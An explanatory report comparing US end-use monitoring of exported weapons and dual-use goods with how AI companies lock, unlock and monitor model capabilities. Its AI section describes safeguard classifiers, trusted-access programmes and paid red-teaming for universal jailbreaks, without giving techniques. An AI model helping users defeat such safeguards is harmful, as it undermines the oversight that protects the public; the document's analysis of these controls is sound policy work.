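# Monitoring how buyers use capabilities that can be switched on after sale

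## Locked capabilities and end-use monitoring

Some products reach the buyer with an ability missing or switched off, which the seller can supply or switch on later. In end-use monitoring, the seller or the seller's government checks what the buyer does with the product after delivery. Governments do this for exported weapons and for some civilian goods with military uses. Companies that sell access to artificial intelligence (AI) models now do something similar, partly because they sell the same model to different customers with different abilities unlocked.

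Italy's Reaper drones show how a capability can be unlocked after sale. The MQ-9 Reaper is a remotely piloted aircraft built by the American company General Atomics. Italy bought four in 2008 and two more in 2009, according to The Aviationist's *First Photos of Italian MQ-9 Block 5 Predator B Emerge* (2024). The US Defense Security Cooperation Agency, or DSCA (2009), which handles government-to-government arms sales, described the later two as "unarmed" when it notified Congress. The Italian government told parliament in February 2008, and again in 2009, that it did not intend to arm the aircraft, according to the Italian defence site Difesa Online. Experience in Afghanistan changed the government's view, and Kington (2021) reported that by 2011 Italy was lobbying the US government for permission to arm them.

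Italy waited four years for US permission to arm its Reaper drones. According to FlightGlobal, until February 2015 the United States limited every foreign operator except Britain's air force to a surveillance-only Reaper. That November the State Department approved a possible sale to Italy of six weaponization kits and their installation, 156 Hellfire missiles, several kinds of guided bomb, and the racks and launchers to carry them, at an estimated $129.6 million (DSCA, 2015). Italy did not take up the offer at the time, which Kington attributes to domestic political unease, and it did not budget money for arming the drones until 2021. In August 2024 the US government told Congress, in a notice reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Arms Sales Notifications* (2024), that Italy already had "MQ-9 Block 5 aircraft with strike capabilities".

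The Aviationist took this as confirmation that Italy had armed its fleet, but the wording is narrower than that. According to *Italy grows Reaper fleet* (Jennings, 2026), Italy first received the newer Block 5 version in 2023, and the upgrade of its five older aircraft was still under way in September 2026. It remains unclear which Italian Reapers can carry weapons, and since when.

The permission came with terms. From June 2015, DSCA's *Note on Principles of Use of Military Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015) obliged US officials to write five promises into every government-to-government sale of military drones or of equipment to arm them, so any Italian contract of that period would have had to contain them. The buyer promised:

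1. not to fit a US drone with strike equipment, American or foreign, without US permission;
2. to use the drone in accordance with international law;
3. to use armed drones in operations involving force only where international law gives a lawful basis, such as self-defence;
4. not to use drones for unlawful surveillance, or for unlawful force against its own population;
5. to train operators, as appropriate, so as to reduce unintended harm.

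In 2020 DSCA's *Revised Notes on Principles of Use of Military Unmanned Aerial Systems* removed the references to strike equipment, and DSCA's current text forbids modifying a US drone with any American or foreign technology without US government consent. The other promises are unchanged. An inspector visiting the hangar can see modifications such as bomb racks and missile rails, but can learn little from a parked aircraft about whether the buyer has kept its promises on surveillance and the use of force.

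### Three ways to unlock a capability

A latent capability is something a product can already do when it is sold, but which the seller has locked, the product refuses to do, or nobody has declared. Unlocking it means making it usable. The Reaper fits this definition a little loosely, since the Italian aircraft needed extra parts. Its latent capability was the airframe's fitness to carry weapons, which the British already relied on. The extra parts also matter for monitoring, because shipping and installing them leaves evidence that can be traced.

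In the Italian case, the buyer asked for the unlock and the seller's government agreed. A buyer can also defeat the lock without asking, for instance by fitting racks from another supplier. Sometimes the product could always do more than anyone had declared, and a buyer who discovers this can use the extra capability without breaking a lock or getting permission.

AI models are open to all three because of how developers make them. Training produces one large set of numbers, the model's weights, which together hold its skills at translation, programming and breaking into computers. The developer has no separate hacking component to leave out, so it uses safeguards to control which skills each customer can use. These safeguards are trained refusals and automatic filters that stop the model from giving certain help.

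In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic launched the same underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5 for everybody and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic explained that Fable uses separate AI systems, called classifiers, to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers. When a classifier detects one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions never triggered a switch, and in those sessions the customer was in effect using Mythos.

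Later versions keep the arrangement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September release describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". For the November release, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos.

In a trusted-access programme, an AI company relaxes safeguards for customers it has vetted. This is the AI counterpart of Washington's letter to Rome, though it can be more selective than a weaponization kit. In June, Anthropic planned to give some biology researchers the model with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cybersecurity filters still on, while its cybersecurity partners had the cybersecurity filters lifted. The company doesn't ship anything to make these changes, because the customer's requests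 go to the same weights under different rules.

Users also try to defeat the lock. A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging requests that makes the safeguards fail, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Before the June launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks in Fable 5. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced none, though the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Anthropic judges that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is "likely impossible". Its stated aim is to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale, so the lock depends partly on monitoring.

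Some capabilities emerge without the developer intending them. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, a step in designing these viruses to carry gene therapies into the body. The company had not explicitly trained its models for this, yet Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at it. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the security skills of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, came from general training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously, not from training on security tasks. In both cases the developer found the skill itself and announced it. But a customer could find such a skill before the seller does, and the seller would have no filter for it because a company can only filter abilities it knows about.

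The virus example is also a case of dual use, where one ability has both civilian and military or harmful uses. The skill that helps design a gene therapy could help someone design a dangerous virus.

### Holding, passing on and misusing

End use is what the buyer does with a product, beyond merely holding it. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists three ways a foreign government can break its agreement under US arms law: using the article for an unauthorised purpose, transferring it to an unauthorised entity, and failing to keep it secure. The first is a purpose violation, in which the approved buyer uses the product in a way the agreement forbids. The second is diversion, which here also covers passing on access to a product, as when a customer lends out a password. Poor security matters mostly because it allows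 diversion through loss or theft.

Inspectors can detect diversion fairly well by counting. US weapons inspectors, for example, bring a list of serial numbers and ask to see each item. Anyone who counted Italy's original six Reapers today would find five, and Italy would have to account for the sixth, which it lost over Libya in 2019. But the count would not show where the other five had flown or whom their cameras had followed. Counting missiles reveals a little more, since a missing one has been fired, lost or passed on, but it does not show whether a strike was lawful.

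Counting items occasionally reveals a purpose violation, when the forbidden use requires a visible change to the item, such as a bomb rack on a drone sold for surveillance. But most forbidden uses require no such change, and the permitted purposes can be very broad. If an agreement names no purposes, US law applies a default list that includes internal security and legitimate self-defence, and two governments can disagree about whether a particular flight serves a permitted purpose.

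A Reaper's ground control station can record the data that the aircraft sends down, as the 2024 notice to Congress describes. That data is evidence of what the aircraft did, but the station belongs to the buyer. The situation is nearly reversed for an AI model that runs on the seller's computers. Every request and answer passes through those computers, but there is hardly anything to count, because ten people sharing one account look like one customer on a list of accounts. An AI company may therefore find a purpose violation easier to spot than a diversion.

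A record of what a customer asked doesn't fully show why they asked. Anthropic points out that the same queries can be beneficial from a security professional and dangerous from an attacker. The seller has more evidence when the customer uses an agent, which is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools and software, because the record also includes what the model did. Breaking into a network takes a series of steps, which is easier to recognise than a single question. Missing it is also worse, because the model has by then done the work.

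End-use monitoring is about the buyer, but AI developers use the word "monitoring" more broadly. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, defines it as any type of measurement of a system once it is at least partly in operation. It sorts material from three workshops and 87 papers into six categories, which cover, among other things, whether the system still works as intended, whether the service is reliable and whether it complies with regulations. Misuse appears under one of the six, security. Most of what the field calls monitoring is therefore about the product, and a company can do a great deal of it without learning much about its customers.

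### Four questions

The cases in the following sections differ so much, from missiles to chat accounts, that it helps to put the same questions to each.

1. Who knows the buyer? Washington knew exactly who was getting the Reapers. A company that sells through resellers may know only the reseller, and one that lets anybody open an account may know little more than an email address and a payment card.
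2. What can anyone see of the use, and who holds the record? An annual visit, a sensor in the product and a full log of requests are very different things to work from.
3. How does misuse come to light? The seller's monitoring is only one route. US officials also hear of possible arms violations from the buyers themselves, from the press and social media, and through intelligence channels, according to GAO. If the news usually arrives from outside, the monitoring is doing less than its existence suggests.
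4. What can the seller then do? US law bars further arms sales to a government in substantial violation of its agreement until the president finds that the violation has stopped and has assurances that it will not recur. The weapons already delivered stay where they are. An AI company that runs its own model can cut a customer off. Anthropic cut off all of them for a time in 2026, when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to what Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, describes as government directives.

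### How AI reaches the buyer

For AI, the answers depend heavily on where the model runs. The company has the most control on its own service, where it holds the weights, handles every request and can change the filters overnight. Even there, it may see little afterwards if the customer has zero data retention, meaning the company does not store prompts and outputs. In June 2026 Anthropic closed that gap for its strongest models by requiring all traffic to be stored for 30 days, including traffic from other companies' platforms. When a cloud provider offers the model to its own customers, the provider knows the buyer, and what the AI company learns depends on its contract with the provider. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the difficulties of monitoring, and who should do the monitoring among the open questions. On isolated networks, such as a military's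 classified systems, the model runs on computers with no outside connection, and the developer sees what the customer chooses to pass on. The developer has the least control over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer does not know who has the model, cannot see how it is used or take it back, and leaves the safeguards under the user's control.

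An exported Reaper is near the isolated network on this scale. The United States cannot watch the flights, but it knows who owns the aircraft. The owner will also want missiles, spare parts and technical help from American suppliers for as long as the aircraft fly.

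## US checks on exported weapons

Italy's drones are a tiny part of the American arms trade. The US government has supplied weapons and military services to more than 100 foreign partners, and its transfers reached a record $117.9 billion in fiscal year 2024, according to GAO. Since 1996, the law has required the government to check what happens to the weapons and services it supplies.

Congress added that duty to the Arms Export Control Act, the main US statute on arms sales. The president must run a monitoring programme that gives "reasonable assurance", as far as practicable, that recipients respect US restrictions on use, transfer and security, and that they use the weapons for the purposes for which the United States provided them. The duty therefore covers use for other purposes as well as diversion, a distinction that is important in GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022), an audit of military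 aid to El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras.

The president divided the work between two departments. The Defense Department monitors government-to-government transfers through a programme called Golden Sentry. The State Department monitors commercial sales, in which an American company sells to a foreign buyer under an export licence, through a programme called Blue Lantern. (The Commerce Department checks civilian goods with military uses.) Which programme covers a weapon depends on how it was sold, and officials sometimes assign weapons to the wrong one. Embassy staff in Guatemala reported some night-vision devices under Golden Sentry until 2020, when officials realised the devices belonged under Blue Lantern.

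### What the inspectors do

DSCA, the agency that handled the Italian sales, runs Golden Sentry. Defense Department teams at US embassies carry out its checks. These teams also manage arms sales and deal with the host country's forces, so the people who have to report violations also have to stay on good terms with the buyer.

A routine check can involve very little work. Each team must observe at least one American-supplied item, or group of items, every quarter, and can do so in the course of other business. When GAO staff toured foreign bases with one team, the team's officials saw some helicopters undergoing maintenance and afterwards filled in a report on them. The form includes a question on whether they have reported a potential violation, and they had not. In Central America, one team completed a check by looking at a social media post of an American-supplied aeroplane taking on COVID-19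 vaccines, and another by watching five helicopters fly at an Independence Day celebration. In both cases officials saw the equipment in use, but only in a use that the buyer was happy to show. Even with this low standard, the teams in Guatemala and Honduras each completed a check every quarter in only one of the five years from 2017 to 2021.

Still, casual observation sometimes reveals possible violations. One official noticed markings on some vehicles that suggested the buyer had passed them to a unit the United States had not approved.

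Enhanced checks are much stricter and apply to equipment that the Defense Department considers sensitive. GAO's examples include some night-vision devices, the Harpoon Block II anti-ship missile and a medium-range air-to-air missile. The team first lists every item by serial number. Each year it counts them all again and inspects the security of the buildings where the buyer stores them. During one count, a team found that some night-vision devices were missing. An official told GAO that he always checked the seals on missile containers, and that if he found a broken one, he would examine the missile for tampering.

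Checking seals is the part of an inspector's work that comes closest to monitoring for an unauthorised unlock. A buyer must open a missile's container before modifying the missile or copying its technology. The method suits missiles because they stay in their containers most of the time, but it would be useless for a vehicle that soldiers drive every day.

Counts of completed checks can also mislead when the list of items requiring them is wrong. In El Salvador, 303 items required enhanced checks, but the embassy team had checked only 35 because it wrongly believed the other 268 were exempt. The team in Honduras made the same mistake with 70 night-vision devices, but a Defense Department spreadsheet showed all the required checks as complete. Nobody was responsible for verifying the lists, so for years officials measured the teams' compliance against the wrong ones. By June 2026, the department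 had told its regional military commands to review the data at least quarterly, according to GAO.

### Blue Lantern

Blue Lantern is more like a background check. An office in the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls runs it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Officials can check a buyer before they grant an export licence, after they grant it but before the goods leave, or after delivery. They have no quota and choose cases with the help of 20 warning signs, such as an unfamiliar buyer or a request for equipment that would be especially harmful if the wrong people obtained it. They also compare licence applications with a watch list, which held about 295,000 names in fiscal year 2025.

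*Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary of the State Department's report by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, gives the latest annual figures. In fiscal 2025 officials began checks on more than 390 licences or licence applications in 82 countries, up from 292 in 70 countries the year before. They closed more than 350 cases and judged 27% of them unfavourable. That share was over a third in fiscal 2024, according to the firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*, and 30% in fiscal 2022, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End-Use Monitoring Report*.

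The drop in the unfavourable share from 2024 to 2025 may well reflect better behaviour by buyers, as the law firm's title suggests, but it may also reflect which cases officials chose to check. Because officials pick cases that look risky, the share is not an estimate of how often American weapons go astray. Refusals to cooperate, the most common reason for an unfavourable result, nevertheless rose from 32 to 55 cases. The unfavourable share in South and Central Asia also rose, from 17% to 50%, but only 4% of the new checks were in that region, so a few cases could account for the change.

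The other leading reasons were damaging information about a foreign party (29 cases), failure to confirm an order or its receipt (20), failure to confirm that the foreign party existed (9) and insecure storage (5). Nearly all of these concern who the buyer is or whether the goods arrived. Damaging information could include misuse of earlier purchases, but the summary does not separately count buyers who used a weapon for a forbidden purpose.

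Blue Lantern has one big advantage over Golden Sentry in that it finds many problems while the seller still has the goods. After an unfavourable check, officials can refuse the licence or remove the suspect company from it. They can also add names to the watch list or refer the case to the office that handles enforcement.

### What happens to a report of misuse

GAO's September 2025 audit examined how the US handles possible violations of government-to-government agreements. An embassy team must report a possible violation immediately to DSCA, the State Department and the regional military command. DSCA enters it in a tracker. The State Department then investigates, decides whether the buyer broke the agreement, and reports to Congress where the law requires it.

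In February 2025 the tracker held 158 incidents, most of them from 2019 to 2024. State Department officials said that they learn of possible violations mainly through the embassy teams' monitoring, and GAO credits the teams with detecting many of the 158. It also gives numbers for several other sources:

| How the incident came to light | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Reports from the buyers themselves | 15 |
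| News and social media | 12 |
| DSCA's own inspection visits | 4 |
| Intelligence channels | 2 |

GAO's figures are evidence that inspectors find lost and misplaced equipment, but they are little evidence of how well inspectors find misuse. GAO does not break the 158 incidents down by type of violation. The embassy teams' finds that it describes mostly concern custody, such as the missing night-vision devices and the vehicles with the wrong markings. DSCA's visits found possible unauthorised use only four times, and some of those cases concerned storage or repairs at unapproved workshops.

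The tracker is also incomplete. State Department staff cannot add incidents to it, and the auditors found three that had gone straight to the department and were missing from the tracker. Other incidents probably never reach the department, because it has not defined which ones it wants reported and embassy officials use their own judgement. Officials in four countries said that if they found, for instance, a storeroom door without the required lock, they might resolve the problem with the buyer before reporting it. A Defense Department official said that teams might also keep quiet about more serious problems, such as badly secured night-vision devices, for fear of upsetting relations with the host country. In one case DSCA and the military spent so long gathering facts that the State Department heard nothing for more than a year.

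The State Department may give a report little attention after receiving it. Of the 53 open cases in the tracker, 23 had reached the department more than three years earlier. One was a report from February 2020 that a US military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organisation. When the auditors asked about it in March 2025, the official responsible did not remember it. In another case, from April 2022, an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile. The tracker gave the missile's serial number. The case was marked as closed in 2024, but the official responsible said he had never investigated it.

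The tracker listed 105 cases as closed. It included no State Department findings for 43 of them and no clear finding for another 30, so another official could look up the result in only 32 cases, fewer than a third. The State office kept no official records of its own for most cases, and staff searched old emails to answer the auditors' questions.

Since January 2019 the State Department has told Congress about three violations. In one, the buyer failed to secure American equipment, and officials briefed Congress informally. The other two involved a single country, where a hostile armed group was operating American-supplied vehicles. The department judged all three "nonsubstantial", so none triggered the legal bar on further sales.

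The law requires department officials to report promptly once they have information that a substantial violation "may have occurred", but they told GAO that they usually don't consider reporting until they have confirmed that a violation did occur. They said that deciding whether a violation was substantial is subjective, and that they might weigh the harm to the United States, the effect on foreign relations and the buyer's past record. That last factor is hard to apply without consistent records of past violations.

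GAO closely examined 12 incidents involving 12 foreign partners and found that US officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those partners while the incidents were under investigation. GAO picked the cases to illustrate different kinds of incident, so the total doesn't represent arms sales in general, and a minor storage problem would hardly justify stopping a fighter sale. But the department could document its findings or actions in only two of the 12 cases. In a separate case, an investigation into possible tampering with a US weapon in November 2023 was still unfinished in February 2025, when the government was considering giving the same partner similar weapons.

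The State Department sometimes acts on violations. After confirming one unauthorised transfer, it paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars it had planned to spend there. When another country moved American fighter jets to bases the United States had not approved, the department sent that country a letter.

### Seeing the weapon without seeing its use

Better records would help with all of this, but they would not fix the main weakness, which is that Golden Sentry visits do not check how buyers use the equipment. Defense Department officials told GAO auditors in 2022 that the visits verify that the buyer still has the equipment and stores it securely. Responsible Statecraft's *Surprise* calls the term end-use monitoring "a bit of a misnomer". The programme's written guidance sets a wider aim, which includes preventing misuse, and the department had cited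 Golden Sentry when a member of Congress asked how it would identify misuse. GAO repeated the finding in 2025.

The Guatemalan jeeps are the best-documented example. Between 2013 and 2018 the United States gave Guatemala 220 jeeps for task forces of police, soldiers and customs officials meant to fight drug trafficking and other crime in the border regions. On 31 August 2018 President Jimmy Morales announced that he would not renew the mandate of a UN-backed commission against impunity, which was reportedly investigating his campaign's finances. The same day, seven of the jeeps, with mounted weapons, circled the US embassy and later parked outside the commission's headquarters. The US government saw this as intimidation. A Guatemalan official replied that the crews had orders to "protect different justice and security entities".

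More allegations followed in October 2018, when several media outlets published a photograph that appeared to show one of the jeeps patrolling a university campus in the capital, where students had protested against Morales. In January 2019 there were two more reports of jeeps patrolling the city. In October 2021 press and social media reports placed them at protests against a mining company in the town of El Estor. Defense Department officials tried to verify the pictures from El Estor but could not determine where or when they were taken, and Guatemala denied sending the jeeps.

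An inspector who counted the jeeps would have found nothing wrong in any of these cases. Officials had checked jeeps in the fiscal year that ended shortly before the El Estor protests, including some at the unit responsible for the earlier incidents.

Neither the State Department nor the Defense Department opened an investigation. The State Department decided that it had no responsibility to investigate because the United States had provided the jeeps under a counter-narcotics law that did not require Golden Sentry monitoring. The Defense Department maintained that its own role was to report allegations to the State Department. At first, the departments recorded only one of the five allegations in their tracking documents. Defense Department officials told GAO that they would have responded in the same way even if Golden Sentry had covered the jeeps.

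The department concluded that Guatemala had repeatedly misused the vehicles. In February 2019 it stopped supplying equipment and training to the task forces, and it kept another 38 jeeps, worth almost $3 million, in storage. It had no authority to take back the jeeps it had already delivered. In May 2022 it asked Guatemala to move them from the task forces to the army. Guatemala agreed but had not moved them by July.

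In a second case, DSCA reported that a foreign partner might be using an American-supplied aircraft for unauthorised purposes. The State Department ruled that this was not a violation, because the sales agreement had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use. It then told the US embassy to get the requirements clarified. Noticing questionable use is usually the hard part, but it made no difference here because the limits were unclear. The same thing could happen with an AI model in military hands, however complete the logs, if the contract is vague about what the customer may do.

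Defense Department officials accept that news of misuse is more likely to come from the media or other outsiders than from their own inspections. This could work if officials followed up outside reports, but neither the Defense Department nor the State Department investigated when a newspaper reported in 2018 that Honduran military police had injured and killed civilians with American-made rifles. State Department officials said it was unclear whether the rifles came from a commercial sale or a Defense Department programme, and so which monitoring programme covered them. When auditors asked whether the State Department used its own annual human rights reports to look for misuse of American equipment, officials said they had not considered it.

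In 2023 the State Department set up a separate process for reports that a foreign force may have harmed civilians with American weapons. Officials first establish whether an American weapon was involved, then assess possible violations, and finally decide how to respond. This process does cover how weapons are used, but it begins only when somebody reports harm.

### Inspection in wartime

In war, buyers use their weapons on a large scale, and inspectors find them much harder to check. In 2022 DSCA changed its rules so that partners in hostile environments could count their own weapons and report the results, to supplement what American officials could see directly. The audits of Israel and Ukraine show how much monitoring still suffers.

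In December 2025, the Defense Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, published *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (DoD OIG, 2025), with parts redacted. By November 2024, the department had records for only 44% of the items that required enhanced monitoring, according to *Over 13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (Noury, 2025). The figure was 69% before the war in Gaza, so nearly a third of the items already lacked records.

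According to The Jerusalem Post, the embassy office could not carry out many of its inspections and serial-number counts because the State Department had restricted travel, the office was short of staff, and Israel's forces had already sent much of the equipment into action. The office kept recording Israel's own notices of weapons fired, which meant relying on the buyer's account of what had happened to them. Neither DSCA nor Central Command, the US military headquarters for the region, noticed the growing gaps.

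The inspector general was concerned that adversaries in the region could acquire sensitive equipment and learn how it works, but said that incomplete monitoring does not imply that Israel misused American weapons. Central Command has agreed to an inspection of the embassy office, in person or remotely, in fiscal year 2026.

The Pentagon's inspector general found in January 2024 that the United States had failed to inventory properly about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in weapons in Ukraine that it considered at high risk of diversion, Responsible Statecraft reported. These included shoulder-fired Stinger anti-aircraft missiles. Few American officials were in the country, and fewer could reach the front, where many of the weapons were. The evaluation did not cover whether any weapons had been diverted, so the $1 billion figure reflects missing paperwork and is not evidence of smuggling. Inventories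 were improving by then, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon watchdog raps 'delinquent' tracking of over $1B in high-tech weapons* (2024).

Commercial sales had the same problem. The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter reported that the State Department suspended routine Blue Lantern checks in Ukraine after Russia's invasion in February 2022 and verified transactions by consulting the Ukrainian embassy in Washington. Limited site visits resumed in fiscal 2023.

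Remote inspection is an obvious remedy, and DoD OIG recommended in an audit on Iraq that Central Command write guidance for it. A video call could confirm the serial number on a missile still in its container, but it would help less with a missile that a unit says it has fired. The buyer also controls what the camera shows in any remote check.

### The case for the programmes

In its reply to the 2022 audit, which GAO printed in full, the Defense Department conceded that its inspectors are unlikely to see misuse because they don't watch foreign forces on operations. It argued that Golden Sentry still provides reasonable assurance as far as practicable, which is all the law requires. It also said that inspection is only one part of the system, since buyers promise to respect the terms and have a "strong self-interest" in keeping the United States willing to sell to them. The department added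 that concerns arise rarely and usually end in consultation, and that most come from a buyer's honest misunderstanding of when it needs American permission.

The auditors answered that Guatemala had misused its jeeps repeatedly, even after American officials complained about the first incident. Their reply is fair, but it rests on one country. Neither side can show how common misuse is. A tracker listed 158 incidents for more than 100 partners over about six years, which might be because most buyers behave well or because most misuse goes unnoticed. Inspectors don't check whether buyers use equipment for unauthorized purposes, so a low count of such violations is weak evidence that they are rare.

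The department's best argument is that self-interest deters buyers from violations. A buyer that depends on the United States for its next aircraft has much to lose from a serious breach. The Guatemalan task forces, for example, lost their supply of equipment. Buyers themselves reported 15 of the tracked incidents, which involved lost items, poor storage and modified equipment. Yearly inspections may encourage such reports, since an inspector would probably discover a missing item anyway. But deterrence works only if violations are likely to be discovered and future sales depend on the result. The $46 billion in approvals suggests that sales often go ahead before anyone knows the result. GAO also warns that embassy officials assessing a new sale may be unaware of past incidents because the State Department has kept poor records. Deterrence is probably stronger for a visible and embarrassing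 act, such as handing missiles to a third country, than for a surveillance flight that no American hears about.

The programmes can more credibly claim to protect technology. If the main fear is that a rival will take apart an American missile, serial numbers, locked stores and unbroken seals are the right things to check, and the buyer's purposes hardly matter. Enhanced monitoring serves this aim better than any other. The aim also explains why the department reserves its closest monitoring for sensitive missiles and night-vision devices, and would have given the Guatemalan jeeps only a routine check.

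Some critics doubt that US officials want to know more. John Lindsay-Poland, who coordinates the campaign group Stop US Arms to Mexico, told The Intercept (2025) that the problems had persisted under both the Biden and Trump administrations, which he blamed on officials putting sales first. Others see a problem of organisation. Responsible Statecraft describes proposals by Dylan Cordle and Jen Spindel of the University of New Hampshire to move all monitoring to the Defense Department, make it easier to hire inspectors quickly, and track weapons with blockchain records. Putting one department in charge could have settled who was responsible for the Guatemalan jeeps and the Honduran rifles. Blockchain records would make the count of weapons more accurate but would not show how the weapons were used.

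The State Department accepted all six recommendations in the 2025 audit, which were to define what embassies should report, set deadlines for investigations and write down its findings. GAO lists all six as still open. In 2022, the Defense Department agreed to evaluate whether Golden Sentry gives reasonable assurance that buyers use equipment only for its intended purpose. In December 2025, its officials said they were working with the State Department to carry out a study.

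## US checks on exported dual-use goods

The Commerce Department monitors dual-use goods, which include machine tools, thermal cameras and the AI chips that smugglers have moved into China. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of these goods and sends officers abroad to check what happened to some of them. Many of the buyers are private companies, and some are importers who resell the goods.

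The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does nearly all of these checks after the goods have shipped. According to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, it completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries that year. Only 54 were pre-licence checks, which test whether a buyer is genuine before anything ships. The other 1,786 were post-shipment verifications, made when the buyer should already have had the goods.

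An export licence can restrict what the buyer does with an item as well as who may own it. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) gives two examples. A licence for chip-making equipment might limit how fine the buyer's circuits can be, and a licence for a chemical might allow its use only in medicines. If the equipment can make finer circuits, only the licence condition stands in the buyer's way. Checking such conditions can take expertise. For one licence covering chip-making tools, the US government gave a team of its engineers a day's training in February 2003 before they examined the equipment in China. They concluded that the company had complied.

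### One check from start to finish

Most checks do not involve a team of engineers. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) examines BIS checks from fiscal 2022 and 2023 that were meant to stop goods reaching Russia and Belarus. It divides a check into five steps: targeting, scheduling, inspection, documentation and reporting. One check concerned a company that was supposed to have received an American shipment in Hong Kong.

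Specialists at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments to check. BIS refuses licences for sensitive goods bound for Russia or Belarus, so the specialists look mainly for goods that might reach them through another country. A specialist proposes each check and a supervisor approves it.

To schedule the visit, the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and an officer arranges the details with the US embassy. The specialist also tries to get the licence, the invoice and pictures of the product from the exporter, so that the officer knows what to look for. Advance notice gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare, but the officer can't do much without the company's cooperation, and the Hong Kong company never replied.

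An export control officer stationed abroad usually carries out the inspection. The officer checks whether the company is genuine, whether it received the goods, and whether it has since used them up or sent them to another country, according to *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Where no officer covers the country, two special agents fly out and complete 25 to 30 checks in a week. Trade-promotion officials from elsewhere in the Commerce Department also do some checks. In a 2025 report on firearms, GAO warned that the same official might promote American exports to a distributor and later have to inspect it. In the Hong Kong case, the officer reported that the company had no premises in the city.

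After the visit, the officer writes a trip report and recommends a rating. The specialist has five days to document the result in the bureau's case system, and a supervisor then decides the final rating.

In the last step, reporting, the specialist puts suspect companies on the bureau's lists and opens an investigative lead where the rules require one. The officer in the Hong Kong case recommended the company for the Unverified List, a public list of foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm. The specialist never nominated it, which supervisors attributed to staff turnover, so the company escaped the list's restrictions even though the inspection had worked.

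### Ratings and lists

BIS gives each check one of three ratings. Its case system linked 676 checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023 mainly to Russia or Belarus, with these results:

| Rating | Meaning | Checks | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The company is using the goods as the licence and the rules allow | 544 | None |
| Unfavourable | There are signs of a violation, such as diversion or unauthorised use | 38 | Watch List and an investigative lead |
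| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | 94 | Watch List, and in some cases a nomination to the Unverified List |

The Watch List is an internal tool that flags licence applications for closer scrutiny. GAO noted in 2004 that a listed company could still get a licence, and that exporters could not know whether a customer was listed because the list was not public.

The Unverified List has more direct effects. Listing a company suspends the licence exceptions that otherwise let exporters ship it certain controlled goods without a licence, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024). For goods that need no licence, the exporter must first get a signed statement in which the buyer agrees, among other things, to hand over its export records on request (eCFR, the government's online code of regulations). Typical reasons for listing are that officials cannot find the company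 at the address on the export documents, or that the company cannot produce the goods for inspection, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 33 Chinese Entities Now on Unverified List*.

BIS can use this list when it lacks the evidence for its harsher Entity List, which names parties it reasonably believes threaten US security or foreign policy. A company that keeps an inspector away from the goods may therefore face restrictions even if nobody has proved a violation. BIS can later lift the restrictions or move the company to the Entity List. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Lifted on 35 Entities* describes a rule in which BIS did both, for different companies.

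### What the auditors found

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found faults in the targeting, record-keeping and follow-up. Eight specialists chose the checks using different methods. One searched for transactions that were 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. Most did not know about or use BIS's main targeting guidelines, and they kept no records of the analysis behind their choices. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand.

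The auditors reviewed 157 of the 676 checks in detail. The case system lacked supporting records, such as shipping papers or evidence from the visit, for 111 of them (71%). When the auditors asked, specialists produced further documents for 79 of these, but for seven they could find nothing, not even the trip report. The auditors reviewed every unfavourable and unverified check but only 25 favourable ones, picked by hand, so the 71% cannot be applied to all 676 checks. The sample did cover the cases where evidence mattered most, and supervisors were deciding ratings without some of that evidence.

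Follow-up was also slow. BIS told the auditors that a company should go on the Watch List within days of an unverified check. Specialists listed the company promptly in 26 of the 94 unverified cases. They took more than a year in 23 cases, with delays of up to 706 days, and had not listed the company in 15. They made 19 of the additions only after the auditors asked for proof. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks had no investigative lead.

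The auditors had also planned to assess how BIS prosecutes violations, but they dropped this because the bureau had closed only seven of the 290 cases it had opened on exports to Russia and Belarus. A case generally takes four or five years, so the low number is weak evidence of neglect, but it means most penalties for wartime diversion were still to come.

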